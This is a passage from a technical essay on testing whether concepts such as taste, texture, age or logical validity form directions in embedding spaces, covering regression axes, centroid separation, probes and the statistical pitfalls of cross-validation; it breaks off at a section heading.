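Regression uses the middle levels to choose the axis. Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018), in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, applied it to a network that classifies images of breast tissue as tumorous or not. An earlier method, concept activation vectors, finds a direction that separates examples of a concept from random images. But many medical concepts, like the size of cell nuclei, are measurements, and calling them present or absent is unnatural. Graziani and colleagues instead chose the vector v that minimises

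Σ(c − v · φ)²

where c is an image's measurement and φ is the network's activation for that image. They called v a regression concept vector. To check whether the network had learned a concept, they used R², the share of the variation in the measurement that the regression accounts for. For one measure of nuclear shape, the Euler coefficient, R² was unstable and averaged close to zero, so they suggested that its vectors might be random directions.

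Regression risks overfitting because, with 300 numbers per embedding and only 50 items, there is nearly always a direction that reproduces any set of ratings perfectly. In *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, Erk and Apidianaki (2024) shuffled the ratings among the words in Grand and colleagues' data, and the regression still fitted perfectly every time.

More items reduce the problem but don't remove it. For 1,032 ingredients with random levels, least squares in 300 dimensions would give an expected R² of about 300/1,031, or a correlation of 0.54, which is higher than the score for umami. A regression axis therefore means little until it has been tested on held-out items. The order of the middle levels along it needs the same test, because those levels were used to fit the axis.

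Erk and Apidianaki addressed this by combining the ratings with antonyms. Their method minimises a weighted sum of two quantities: the squared error in predicting the ratings, and one minus the cosine between the fitted axis and the antonym axis. The best version also adds the antonyms to the data as items with extreme ratings. In GloVe, the antonym axes put 64% of pairs in the right order, compared with 54% for ratings alone and 80% for the best combination. The average gain from adding ratings was 27 percentage points for the fifth of features with the poorest antonym axes, but under 2 for the fifth with the best.

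The 80% figure is somewhat inflated because it includes pairs in which one of the two words had helped to fit the axis. Neu, Dillon and Erk (2025), in *Interpretable dimensions support an effect of agentivity and telicity on split intransitivity*, repeated the comparison with a slightly different set of GloVe embeddings and counted only pairs in which both words were held out. On those pairs, accuracy was 63% with antonyms and 70% with Erk and Apidianaki's method, an improvement less than half as large as in the original comparison.

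Neu and colleagues also tried fitting the order of the ratings instead of their values. For each pair of training words in which b has a clearly higher rating than a, their method adds a penalty of

max(0, m − y_b + y_a)

where y is a word's projection and m is a minimum gap. Once b is at least m beyond a, the penalty is zero, however large the gap becomes. This method also put 70% of held-out pairs in the right order, without needing any antonyms.

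Which method to use depends on the claim being tested. Erk and Apidianaki's squared error is smallest when projections rise in proportion to the ratings, so it favours a linear gradient. Neu and colleagues' penalty favours only the right order with some space between items, which is closer to what rho measures.

### Age and head position in images

The most thorough test of ordering along an axis uses image embeddings. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *On the rankability of visual embeddings*, call an embedding "rankable" for an attribute if some axis puts all the items in the right order. They tested seven image encoders (models that turn images into embeddings) on attributes including age, crowd size and head angle. They fitted each axis by regression and measured rho on separate test images.

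They also measured three reference points. The floor is the rho from an encoder with random weights. One ceiling is the rho from a small nonlinear neural network that predicts the attribute from the embedding. A higher ceiling comes from retraining the encoder itself on the attribute. The table gives averages over the seven encoders.

| Attribute (dataset) | Untrained encoder | Single axis | Nonlinear prediction | Retrained encoder |
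|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (UTKFace) | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Age (Adience) | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Crowd size (UCF-QNRF) | 0.22 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Head pitch, up or down | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Head yaw, left or right | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| Head roll, sideways tilt | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.86 |

For age, a single axis recovers nearly as much of the ordering as the nonlinear network does. The scores are also too high for a single step between two values. Faces in Adience are sorted into eight age groups, and if the groups were equally common, a step could score at most 0.76. Six of the seven encoders scored higher than that on the test images, and the best reached 0.93. No comparable result exists for the tastes in FlavorGraph.

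The reference points also help to explain low scores. Retrained encoders can rank head roll well, so the task is possible, but even the nonlinear network ranks it poorly from the original embeddings, so most of the information about roll is missing from them. For yaw, the nonlinear network does noticeably better than the axis, so the embeddings contain some information about yaw that does not lie along a single line. Individual encoders also differ widely from the average. DINOv2, which was trained on images alone, reached 0.80 for yaw and 0.51 for roll, while three encoders trained to match images with captions (CLIP models) scored below 0.1 for roll. Sonthalia and colleagues suspect that an attribute is easier to rank when it varies more in the training data.

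An untrained encoder still gets a rho of 0.41 for head pitch, presumably because random weights preserve some simple visual differences between the images. Zero is therefore not always the right floor for comparison. Radzikowski and Chen's study has no baseline from an untrained embedding.

Sonthalia and colleagues also drew axes from extreme examples, as in ordinal projection. On Adience, an axis drawn from two images, one from each end of the age range, had an average rho of about 0.75. Regression on equally few labelled images scored close to zero and needed roughly a thousand to catch up. An axis from two faces should also pick up everything else that differs between them, such as lighting and pose, so it can only work if age makes a large difference to the embedding. For a weaker signal like the taste of an ingredient, a couple of examples at each end would probably be far too few.

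Describing the two extremes in words worked less well. In the CLIP models, the best of 100 pairs of text descriptions reached 0.78 for age on Adience, compared with 0.92 for regression on images. The gap was wider for how recently a photograph was taken (0.45 compared with 0.79).

More than one axis can get a good score. The age axes from Adience and UTKFace had a cosine of just 0.36, yet the Adience axis scored 0.68 when ranking UTKFace faces, and the UTKFace axis scored 0.55 when ranking Adience faces.

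Axes for unrelated attributes sometimes produced surprisingly strong correlations too. Projections onto an axis for crowd size correlated with age at −0.39 for the faces in Adience, and projections onto an axis for the aesthetic quality of photographs correlated with crowd size at 0.49 for a set of crowd scenes. These correlations are about as strong as those for sweet and umami. A similar check for food would correlate the sweetness ratings with projections onto axes unrelated to taste, to see how unusual a correlation of 0.39 is.

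## Testing for two groups by centroid separation

Sour and bitter showed no order in the ordinal projection, so Radzikowski and Chen asked a simpler question about them: do the notably sour ingredients lie apart from all the others? They asked the same about five textures. The test, centroid separation, has five steps:

1. Average the embeddings of the items labelled No, and do the same for the items labelled Yes.
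2. Subtract the No centroid from the Yes centroid and divide the difference by its length to get an axis.
3. Project every item onto the axis.
4. Calculate Cohen's d, the gap between the two groups' mean projections divided by the standard deviation within the groups.
5. Run a Mann–Whitney test of whether Yes items tend to rank above No items.

In the graded version of the toy space, the moderately and very sweet foods form the Yes group. The No centroid is (2, 1) and the Yes centroid is (4.25, 4). Their difference, (2.25, 3), has length 3.75, so the axis is (0.6, 0.8), the same as before. The mean projections are 2.0 and 5.75. The squared distances of the six items from their group's mean add up to 7.63. Dividing by 4 (six items minus two groups) gives a variance of 1.91 and a standard deviation of 1.38, so d is 3.75/1.38 = 2.7. In the binary version, the means are 2.0 and 7.0, the standard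 deviation is 0.6, and d is 8.3.

The Mann–Whitney statistic, U, counts the pairs of one Yes and one No item in which the Yes item lies further along the axis, with ties counting as half. It ignores the distance between the items, and both versions of the toy space score 8 out of 8. Dividing U by the number of pairs gives the chance that a random Yes item outranks a random No item, called the AUROC in machine learning. The p-value is the probability of getting a U at least as far from half the number of pairs as the observed U, if the labels were unrelated to the projections.

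That probability depends heavily on the number of items. With two No items out of six, even perfect separation has a one-sided p-value of 1/15. With 100 Yes items out of 1,032, a 60% chance that a Yes item outranks a No item is enough for p < 0.001. The p-value also assumes that the labels played no part in choosing the axis, which is false when the same items are used to build the axis and test it.

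### How far apart the groups are

If the projections in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, d converts into more tangible quantities. Measured in standard deviations, the gap between one random Yes item and one random No item has a mean of d and a spread of √2. So

chance that Yes outranks No = Φ(d/√2)

overlap of the two curves = 2Φ(−d/2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The table applies these formulas to Radzikowski and Chen's results with all 1,032 merged ingredients. The last column gives d for the 6,653 original entries.

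| Concept | d | Chance that Yes outranks No | Overlap | d before merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardness | 1.26 | 81% | 53% | 0.59 |
| Moisture | 1.17 | 80% | 56% | 0.63 |
| Fattiness | 1.02 | 76% | 61% | 0.48 |
| Crunchiness | 0.93 | 74% | 64% | 0.48 |
| Bitter | 0.91 | 74% | 65% | 0.64 |
| Sour | 0.84 | 72% | 67% | 0.62 |
| Chewiness | 0.79 | 71% | 69% | 0.52 |

A d of 0.8 is large by a common rule of thumb, but two curves that far apart still share more than two thirds of their area. On held-out ingredients, d falls to 0.58 for both sour and bitter. Any binary signal at that separation is noisy. A random sour ingredient outranks a random non-sour one about 66% of the time, and the best cut-off would sort a balanced set of ingredients with 61% accuracy.

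The seven results in the table are also not fully independent. The hardness and moisture axes have a cosine of −0.71, so the two largest values mostly reflect one contrast, between dry, hard foods and soft, wet ones. Merging duplicates raised every d, but some of the increase may come from the smaller number of items, since centroids averaged over fewer embeddings tend to be further apart by chance.

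### The same subtraction in language models

Researchers who study language models call the same axis the "difference of means". They average a model's internal activations over texts that have a property and over texts that lack it, then subtract one average from the other. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), which examines how models handle conflicting instructions, treats this and logistic regression as standard ways to find a direction.

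In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) used this test to find out why common sense interferes with models' logic. They gave ten models a set of syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion, and asked whether each was valid. Qwen2.5-32B recognised every valid argument whose conclusion was true in the real world, but only 61% of those with a false conclusion, such as "Some dogs are cats".

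To get a validity vector at each layer, Bertolazzi and colleagues averaged the activations just before the answer for arguments the model labeled valid, then subtracted the average for those it labeled invalid. They computed a plausibility vector the same way from statements the model labeled true or false. In late layers of Qwen2.5-32B, adding or subtracting the corresponding vector flipped nearly all of the answers. In two of the models, the validity and plausibility vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.53 to 0.64, while the validity vector's cosine similarity with vectors for two unrelated distinctions was at most 0.17 in absolute value. The overlap between validity and plausibility is consistent with the models' tendency to confuse them.

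Bertolazzi and colleagues note that plausibility is a matter of degree, but they treated it as binary to compare it with validity, which is binary. Their plausibility vector therefore comes from two averages, and a statement that is only fairly plausible could lie anywhere between or beyond them.

### Logistic regression finds a different direction

A logistic regression probe uses the same labels as centroid separation. It fits a direction w and a constant b so that 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + b)) is close to 1 when x is the embedding of a Yes item and close to 0 when x is the embedding of a No item. The direction w can be well away from that of the difference of means.

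Suppose each embedding has two numbers. The first is 1 higher on average for Yes items, and the second has the same average in both groups. Within each group, both numbers have a standard deviation of 1 and they correlate at 0.8. The difference of means is (1, 0), and d along it is 1. Along (1, −0.8), the gap between the means is still 1, but subtracting 0.8 times the second number cancels noise the two numbers share. The standard deviation falls to 0.6, and d rises to 1.67 without any change in the embeddings.

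*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the second kind of direction a "filter", because it is the easiest one to read the concept from. The difference of means is a "pattern", the direction in which the activations move when the concept changes. Both belong to one family,

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(m_Yes − m_No)

where m_Yes and m_No are the centroids, Σ is the covariance matrix within the groups, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is zero, w is the filter, and as λ grows, w turns towards the difference of means. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), which studies a family of this kind, explains that the difference of means separates two groups poorly if the items also vary a lot along it within each group. The d values for food could therefore understate how well some other axis would separate sour ingredients from the rest.

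The choice of direction matters less for testing whether a concept is graded or binary. If the concept follows the one-axis equation and the noise averages out, projecting onto w instead of a only multiplies g(level) by a·w. Unless a·w is zero, this preserves whether g is a gradient or a step.

The difference of means is usually easier to estimate than the weights of a logistic probe. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) split topics into halves, derived a direction from each half, and checked how well the two agreed. For English text in one model, agreement was 0.86 for differences of means and 0.52 for probe weights. For Yoruba, it was 0.11 and −0.02, so neither method found a stable direction.

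### Accurate probes can miss the concept

A probe can separate two groups well by using something that merely accompanies the concept. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, measured how often this happens in ResNet50, an image classifier. For each of 148 kinds of object, they trained a logistic probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without. The activations have so many dimensions that every probe classified its training images perfectly.

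They then built deliberately wrong probes. For the concept "horse", they collected images without horses that the first probe had misclassified as horses, and trained a second probe to tell these from other images without horses. Across all the concepts, such probes still identified the real objects in new images with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes. The average cosine between the two kinds of probe was 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the probes for "sink" and "toilet". The probe for "car" responded partly to roads and vegetation.

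The difference of means did no better. In another comparison, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues replaced the test images' backgrounds with random ones, and also measured how much of the evidence for an object came from the part of the image containing it.

| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy with random backgrounds | Evidence from the object itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 83% | 55% | 16% |
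| Difference of means | 80% | 54% | 14% |
| Probe trained on object outlines | 63% | 59% | 23% |

Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so most of the first two methods' improvement over guessing depended on the backgrounds. More training images improved logistic regression but not the difference of means. If 99 of 100 horse photographs include a pasture, the one without a pasture barely changes the average, but logistic regression can adjust to it.

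This seems to conflict with *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, which reports better results the closer its directions were to the difference of means. That experiment used Waterbirds, a set of bird images with misleading backgrounds. I think the safest reading is that averaging protects against random noise but not against a second property that differs between the groups. The harm from that property depends on the data and on what the direction is used for.

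For sourness, the most likely second property is being a fruit. Suppose a fifth of all ingredients are sour, and that 60% of the sour ingredients and 15% of the rest are fruit. If fruit lie 1.5 standard deviations further along the axis than other foods, the means of the sour and non-sour groups differ by 0.45 × 1.5 = 0.68. Mixing fruit with other foods widens the spread within each group, to about 1.16 on average. The resulting d is 0.58, the same as the held-out value, even though this hypothetical axis contains no information about sourness beyond whether an ingredient is a fruit.

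Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues' method would work as a check here. A researcher could take the non-sour ingredients that project furthest along the sour axis, draw a new axis to them from the other non-sour ingredients, and test whether it separates the sour ingredients equally well. The researcher could also compare the embeddings with a simple baseline. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, a classifier that saw only basic facts about each prompt, such as the type of constraint, reached 80% accuracy. The best probe of the activations reached 97%, which is 47 points above chance but only 17 above that baseline. For food, the baseline could be a classifier that knows only an ingredient's category, such as fruit, spice or dairy product.

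### Why a concept would have a direction at all

The best-developed theory of these directions concerns concepts with two values. In their 2023 paper, Park and colleagues estimated a direction for each concept by averaging the differences between the words in its pairs, such as "king" and "queen". If no word appears in more than one pair, this equals the difference between the two groups' centroids. Using pairs helps isolate the concept because the subtraction removes properties that both words share, such as being royal and being English. A probe trained on ordinary text might instead learn that French texts are more often about men and include that in its direction for French. Recipes offer few such pairs, although sweetened and unsweetened yoghurt would be one.

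For 26 of the 27 concepts tested in LLaMA-2's word vectors, the difference between the two words in a pair lined up with the average difference for the other pairs much better than differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts.

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) explains why training might produce such directions. In its simplified model of language, a list of yes-or-no concepts determines each word. A text settles some of these concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but not gender.

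Their first argument assumes that the odds of female against male are the same in every text that leaves gender open. The log odds of one word against another are the dot product of the text's vector with the difference between the two words' vectors. So queen − king and woman − man must have the same dot product with each of these texts' vectors, which makes the two differences equal except for any part at right angles to all of those vectors.

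Odds in real language aren't that regular, so Jiang and colleagues' second argument relies on how models learn. In a text about a woman, "king" should have a probability of zero. A model of this type can only approach zero, so training keeps increasing the relevant dot products. They prove that in a simplified version of this problem, with fixed text vectors, gradient descent (the standard training method) gradually turns all the differences for a concept in the same direction. In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine between differences for the same concept was at least 0.97. In LLaMA-2, the alignment between texts and words was weaker, but it was stronger for matching concepts than for others.

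The word-pair method has several gaps. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) observes that no pair of single words defines truthfulness, and that one pair can fit several concepts. Lee and colleagues add that the method doesn't extend naturally to a feature like the Golden Gate Bridge, which has no opposite.

The 2025 extension by Park and colleagues addresses the last problem by assigning a vector to any yes-or-no attribute, such as being an animal. They require that adding the vector to a text's representation make animal words more likely without favouring one animal over another. Adding it changes the log odds of "dog" against "cat" by the vector's dot product with the difference between the two words' embeddings, so this dot product must be zero. All animal words therefore have the same projection onto the vector,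 and with a suitable choice of origin all other words have a projection of zero. A set of categories such as {mammal, bird, reptile, fish} is then represented by a shape with one corner for each member.

This code is purely binary, but that follows from the definition, and Park and colleagues expect real models to only approximate it. To estimate the vectors in Gemma-2B, they used a method that favours directions along which the words with an attribute vary little. That is reasonable for finding a two-valued code, but it works against finding a graded one. If the model represented robins as more bird-like than penguins, the method would tend to choose a direction that hides the difference.

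### Final layers and random vectors

Both of Park and colleagues' papers cover only the last step of a language model, where the vector for a text is compared with the vectors for possible next words. They leave out the intermediate layers, where researchers such as Bertolazzi and colleagues usually look for directions.

Another objection is that concept directions could be nearly perpendicular by chance, because random directions in a space with many dimensions usually are. The theory predicts perpendicular directions for concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, and Park and colleagues found that most of their 27 directions were nearly perpendicular. But the cosine between two random directions in n dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is 0.02 for the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma-2B and 0.06 for the 300 of FlavorGraph. The cosine of 0.01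 between the sour and bitter axes is therefore typical of unrelated directions, while the 0.60 between umami and salty is about ten standard deviations from zero.

Park and colleagues also rescale the space before measuring angles so that the word vectors vary equally in every direction, which tends to bring the vectors even closer to perpendicular. In the extreme case, six words have six mutually perpendicular vectors of length one. The centroid of any three of these vectors has a dot product of 1/3 with each of those three and zero with the others, so even a meaningless category of three words has a perfect two-valued code.

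Held-out words provide a better test. The nonsense category in the six-word example fails it, because the centroid of two members has a dot product of zero with the third. Park and colleagues (2025) built vectors for 593 noun categories from 70% of the words in each and projected the remaining 30% onto them. On a scale where the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for other words, the held-out members were close to 1. When the researchers shuffled the word vectors, the held-out members fell to about 0. So these categories have directions in Gemma-2B, though the right angles alone would be poor evidence for them.

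### Graded concepts pass too

Jiang and colleagues' theory, like Park and colleagues', doesn't show whether a concept is graded. Their model treats an ingredient as either sour or not, so the proofs don't cover where a slightly sour one would lie. Finding a direction for a concept also doesn't show that the concept has only two values. One of the 26 successful concepts in LLaMA-2 was the difference between common and uncommon words, estimated from synonyms such as "bad" and "terrible". Word frequency varies continuously, but its direction passed the same test as the direction for gender.

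Cohen's d has the same limitation. For example, a linear gradient might have five levels with means of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, equally many items at each level, and noise with a standard deviation of 2. If the two lower levels are labelled No and the three upper ones Yes, the group means are 0.5 and 3. The differences between levels raise the standard deviation within the groups only from 2 to 2.12, so d is 2.5/2.12 = 1.18. A pure step of height 2.36 with the same noise has the same d.

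Some graded concepts pass the separation test in Radzikowski and Chen's results. They report significant separation for all five tastes, including sweet, salty and umami, which they describe as gradients. They classify moisture, which has the second-highest d in the table, as a binary texture. But projections onto the moisture axis correlate at 0.40 with measured water content across 712 ingredients, and the ordinal projection for moisture gave a rho of 0.38, almost the same as the 0.39 for sweet.

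## What cross-validation adds

Both tests measure items along an axis built from those same items. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls this circular analysis, or "double dipping", which means using the same data to define a variable and to draw conclusions about it. Cross-validation avoids the problem by building the axis from some of the items and measuring the others.

### Each item pulls the axis towards itself

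If 100 ingredients have the label Yes, each one contributes a hundredth of the Yes centroid. Its dot product with that centroid therefore includes a hundredth of its dot product with itself. For embeddings of length one, the dot product of an ingredient with itself is 1, while its dot product with a random other ingredient averages only 0.28. So every Yes ingredient lies slightly further towards the Yes end than a new ingredient of the same kind would, and every No ingredient slightly further towards the No end.

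In a space with many dimensions, these small pulls can add up to a wide gap. Wei, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Direction-Projection-Permutation for High Dimensional Hypothesis Tests*, drew two samples of 50 points from the same bell-shaped distribution in 1,000 dimensions. The samples still looked very well separated along an axis fitted to tell them apart.

To calculate the size of the effect, suppose someone assigns n₁ Yes labels and n₀ No labels at random. Let V be the variance of the embeddings summed over all directions. The Yes centroid differs from the true average by a random vector with a mean squared length of V/n₁, and the No centroid by one with a mean squared length of V/n₀. The squared distance between the two centroids therefore averages V(1/n₁ + 1/n₀). The distance itself is also the gap between the groups' mean projections.

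Cohen's d divides the gap by the standard deviation along the axis. If the items vary equally in D directions and not at all in any other, the variance along the axis is V/D, so

d ≈ √(V(1/n₁ + 1/n₀) / (V/D)) = √(D(1/n₁ + 1/n₀))

Real embeddings vary more in some directions than in others. The formula still holds approximately if D is the participation ratio,

D = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

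where each λ is the variance along one of the principal directions, a set of perpendicular directions in which the items vary without correlation. The participation ratio is an effective number of dimensions. For example, three directions with variances of 4, 1 and 1 count as 36/18 = 2.

The table applies the formula to 1,032 items with random labels. These are calculated values, not measurements.

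| Yes and No items | d at D = 30 | d at D = 100 | d at D = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 and 532 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 1.08 |
| 100 and 932 | 0.58 | 1.05 | 1.82 |
| 20 and 1,012 | 1.24 | 2.26 | 3.91 |

Meaningless labels can easily produce a d above 0.8, the usual threshold for a large effect. On held-out items the expected d is zero, because their positions are unrelated to the labels used to fit the axis.

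Merging duplicates can also inflate d. By the formula, going from 6,653 entries to 1,032 makes the random-label d about 2.5 times as large if D and the share of Yes items stay the same.

### Ten folds and twenty repeats

Radzikowski and Chen acknowledge that their full-data scores are too high, and they give a held-out score for each concept. Radzikowski and Chen use the following procedure:

1. Shuffle the ingredients and divide them into ten folds of roughly equal size.
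2. Set one fold aside and build the axis from the other nine.
3. Project the ingredients in the remaining fold onto this axis, and calculate rho or d for them alone.
4. Do the same for each of the other folds, with a new axis every time.
5. Repeat everything with new shuffles until there are twenty rounds, then take the mean and standard deviation of the 200 scores.

For the nutritional axes, the procedure also recalculates the boundaries between the lowest, middle and highest thirds from the nine training folds, so the held-out ingredients do not affect cut-offs such as the one for "high protein".

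| Concept | Score | All ingredients | Held-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chilli heat | rho | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| Climate, by latitude | rho | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Umami | rho | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Viscosity | rho | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Salty | rho | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Sweet | rho | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Processing | rho | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Bitter | rho | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Sour | rho | −0.02 | −0.04 |
| Hardness | d | 1.26 | 0.84 |
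| Moisture | d | 1.17 | 1.00 |
| Fattiness | d | 1.02 | 0.83 |
| Crunchiness | d | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| Bitter | d | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Sour | d | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Chewiness | d | 0.79 | 0.60 |

Cross-validation lowers the correlations for umami, salty and sweet by only about 0.02 each, so circularity explains very little of them. The drop is larger for concepts with fewer ingredients, such as climate (509) and viscosity (285), which applies only to liquids and semi-liquids. Correlations for the five nutritional axes fall from 0.44–0.47 to between 0.34 (fat) and 0.42 (carbohydrates).

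The losses in d look much bigger than the losses in rho partly because the two measures are on different scales. If a tenth of ingredients are sour, d values of 0.84 and 0.58 correspond to correlations of 0.24 and 0.17 between the yes-or-no label and the projection. Still, the losses in d are uneven enough to change the ranking. Moisture moves above hardness, and chewiness, which had the lowest d on the full data, moves slightly above sour and bitter.

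The held-out scores also help to judge whether merging duplicates made the concepts easier to separate. The full-data d for the original 6,653 entries is, if anything, too high, yet the held-out d after merging is higher still for all five textures (for hardness, 0.84 compared with 0.59). Merging therefore probably did help with textures. For bitter and sour, the held-out d after merging is 0.58, below the original 0.64 and 0.62, so there is no evidence here that merging helped.

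In one respect, a held-out d is too low. An axis estimated from a limited number of items points slightly in the wrong direction, which narrows the gap between new items. Let Δ be the separation along the ideal axis between the two true centroids. If items vary equally in all D effective directions, then

full-data d ≈ √(Δ² + D(1/n₁ + 1/n₀))

held-out d ≈ Δ² / full-data d

Multiplying the two scores therefore gives Δ². For sour, 0.84 × 0.58 is 0.49, so Δ is about 0.70. For bitter, Δ is about 0.73. By the same equations, random labels with groups of the same sizes would give a d of about 0.47 for sour and 0.55 for bitter. These rough estimates from a simplified model suggest that more than half of the full-data d could have arisen by chance, but that a real separation remains.

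### Fifty-seven spicy ingredients

Chilli heat has by far the steepest fall. There are only 57 spicy ingredients, so each fold contains five or six. If two rankings of n items are unrelated, rho has a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.45 for six items. The 200 fold scores for heat have a standard deviation of 0.43, so they vary about as much as they would by chance alone.

Radzikowski and Chen suggest that the true rho probably lies between 0.20 and 0.76, because such small folds give noisy estimates. Noise explains why the scores vary, but not why their average is so low. Small groups do pull rho slightly towards zero, but for normally distributed data with a rho of 0.79 in a large sample, the average rho in groups of six is about 0.70, still far above 0.20.

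The full-data score is less trustworthy than the cross-validated one. Each end of the heat axis is the average of about 19 ingredients. If D is 30, random heat values would separate the two ends by a d of about 1.8, which corresponds to a full-data rho of roughly 0.5. The true correlation is therefore probably much closer to 0.20 than to 0.76.

### Why 200 scores are not 200 measurements

The 200 test folds are not independent, so dividing 0.43 by √200 does not give a valid standard error for the held-out rho. The result would be 0.03, which would put the rho of 0.20 more than six standard errors above zero. There are only 57 ingredients, and each appears in twenty of the test folds. The axes also overlap because their training sets share ingredients. *Estimating the standard error of cross-Validation-Based estimators of classifier performance* (2019) notes that with K folds, the training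 sets for items in two different folds have K − 2 folds in common, which is eight out of ten here.

Statisticians call this mistake pseudoreplication. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%.

Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, give the variance of an average over K random splits as

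σ²/K + τ(K − 1)/K

where σ² is the variance of the score from one split and τ is the covariance between the scores from two splits. More splits shrink the first term towards zero, but the second approaches τ, which depends on the number of items. An approximation from 2003 by Nadeau and Bengio sets τ to σ² times the share of items held out. With a tenth held out, 200 splits have a variance of 0.1045σ², the same as 9.6 independent splits. The standard error for chilli heat is then 0.43 × √0.1045 = 0.14, and 0.20 is only about 1.4 standard errors above zero. So the held-out result is weak evidence that FlavorGraph orders ingredients by heat at all.

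The approximation may be too pessimistic, since it limits the benefit of repeated splits to that of a test set 5 times larger. In simulations by Eve and colleagues with a fifth of the data held out, 200 splits reduced the noise from limited test data as much as a test set 5 to 15 times larger would have, depending on the learning algorithm. They therefore recommend using many splits, but even the largest gain they found, a factor of 15, is far less than a factor of 200.

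No method always gives the right standard error from the fold scores. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no estimator of the variance of the cross-validation estimate is unbiased for every distribution. They also showed that estimators that ignore the overlap between folds can grossly underestimate this variance. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) warns that averaging K folds doesn't generally reduce uncertainty by a factor of √K.

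For the larger concepts, counting each ingredient once provides a simple check. If 100 ingredients are sour, the standard error of d is roughly √(1/100 + 1/932) = 0.11, so a d of 0.58 is more than five standard errors above zero.

### Pooling the held-out projections

Averaging the fold scores compares ingredients only within the same fold. In one shuffle of the spicy ingredients, 135 of the 1,596 possible pairs share a fold. Repeating the procedure helps because about 83% of pairs share a fold at least once in twenty shuffles. A small fold can also lack a whole group. If only 20 of 1,032 ingredients had a Yes, about one random fold in eight would contain none of them, and d couldn't be calculated for that fold.

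The alternative is to pool the held-out projections from all ten folds and calculate a single score. This uses every pair, but it compares items projected onto slightly different axes. *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) reports that pooling biases the AUROC downwards, while averaging across folds gives it a high variance in small datasets. The paper recommends holding out one Yes and one No item at a time, so that each comparison uses a single model. This would take little compute for a centroid axis, which needs only a subtraction to build.

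*Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) explains where the downward bias comes from. Holding out a Yes item slightly lowers the share of Yes items in the training data. Many models make predictions close to the training average, so the held-out item gets a lower prediction. On random data, logistic regression had an average AUROC of 0.23, where an unbiased result would be 0.5. The bias disappeared when the researchers also removed one training item with the opposite label each time, which kept the share of Yes items constant.

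A projection onto a centroid axis has no term for the share of Yes items, so it should be less vulnerable. Its zero point still shifts between folds, because the background shared by all embeddings projects differently onto each axis. Subtracting the training items' average projection in each fold largely corrects for this. A researcher can then average each ingredient's twenty held-out projections and calculate one rho from the 57 averages. For unrelated rankings of 57 items, rho has a standard deviation of 0.13, so pooling would make the result for chilli heat easier to interpret but hardly more certain.

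### Bracket depth and the size of numbers

Regression can produce a much larger gap between training and held-out scores than subtracting centroids does. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) tested how three language models represent ordered quantities, including how deeply text is nested inside brackets and a number's order of magnitude. They trained linear probes on the activations for 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and tested them on another 1,000.

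For bracket depth, which ranged from 0 to 10, the probes reached at least 99% accuracy on the training tokens but only 53–57% on the test tokens. Bassi and Tomar think the probes learned which bracket characters tended to occur at which depths in the training data. The test accuracy is still far above the 9% that guessing would give, so the activations contain information about depth.

For probes predicting the size of numbers, R² was above 0.93 on the training tokens in all three models, but the best test values were 0.54, 0.55 and 0.69. At one layer of Gemma-2-9B, R² was 0.99 on the training tokens and −2.92 on the test tokens, which means the squared error in testing was nearly four times that of always guessing the average. Each activation in this model has 3,584 dimensions, so with 4,000 training tokens, ordinary least squares would reach a training R² of about 0.9 even for random targets.

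The gap does not occur for every concept. For indentation in computer code and column position in tables, test accuracy was at least 94% in every model.

Even these test scores are slightly too high, because Bassi and Tomar report the layer with the best test score out of 26 to 42 layers. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, point out that a score used to choose between options is no longer an independent estimate of performance. Choosing the layer on one set of held-out items and measuring the result on another would fix this. The food study has no layers to choose from, but Radzikowski and Chen gave sour and bitter a second test after both had failed the first. Choosing between only two tests probably adds little to a d of 0.58.

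### Shuffled labels and random concepts

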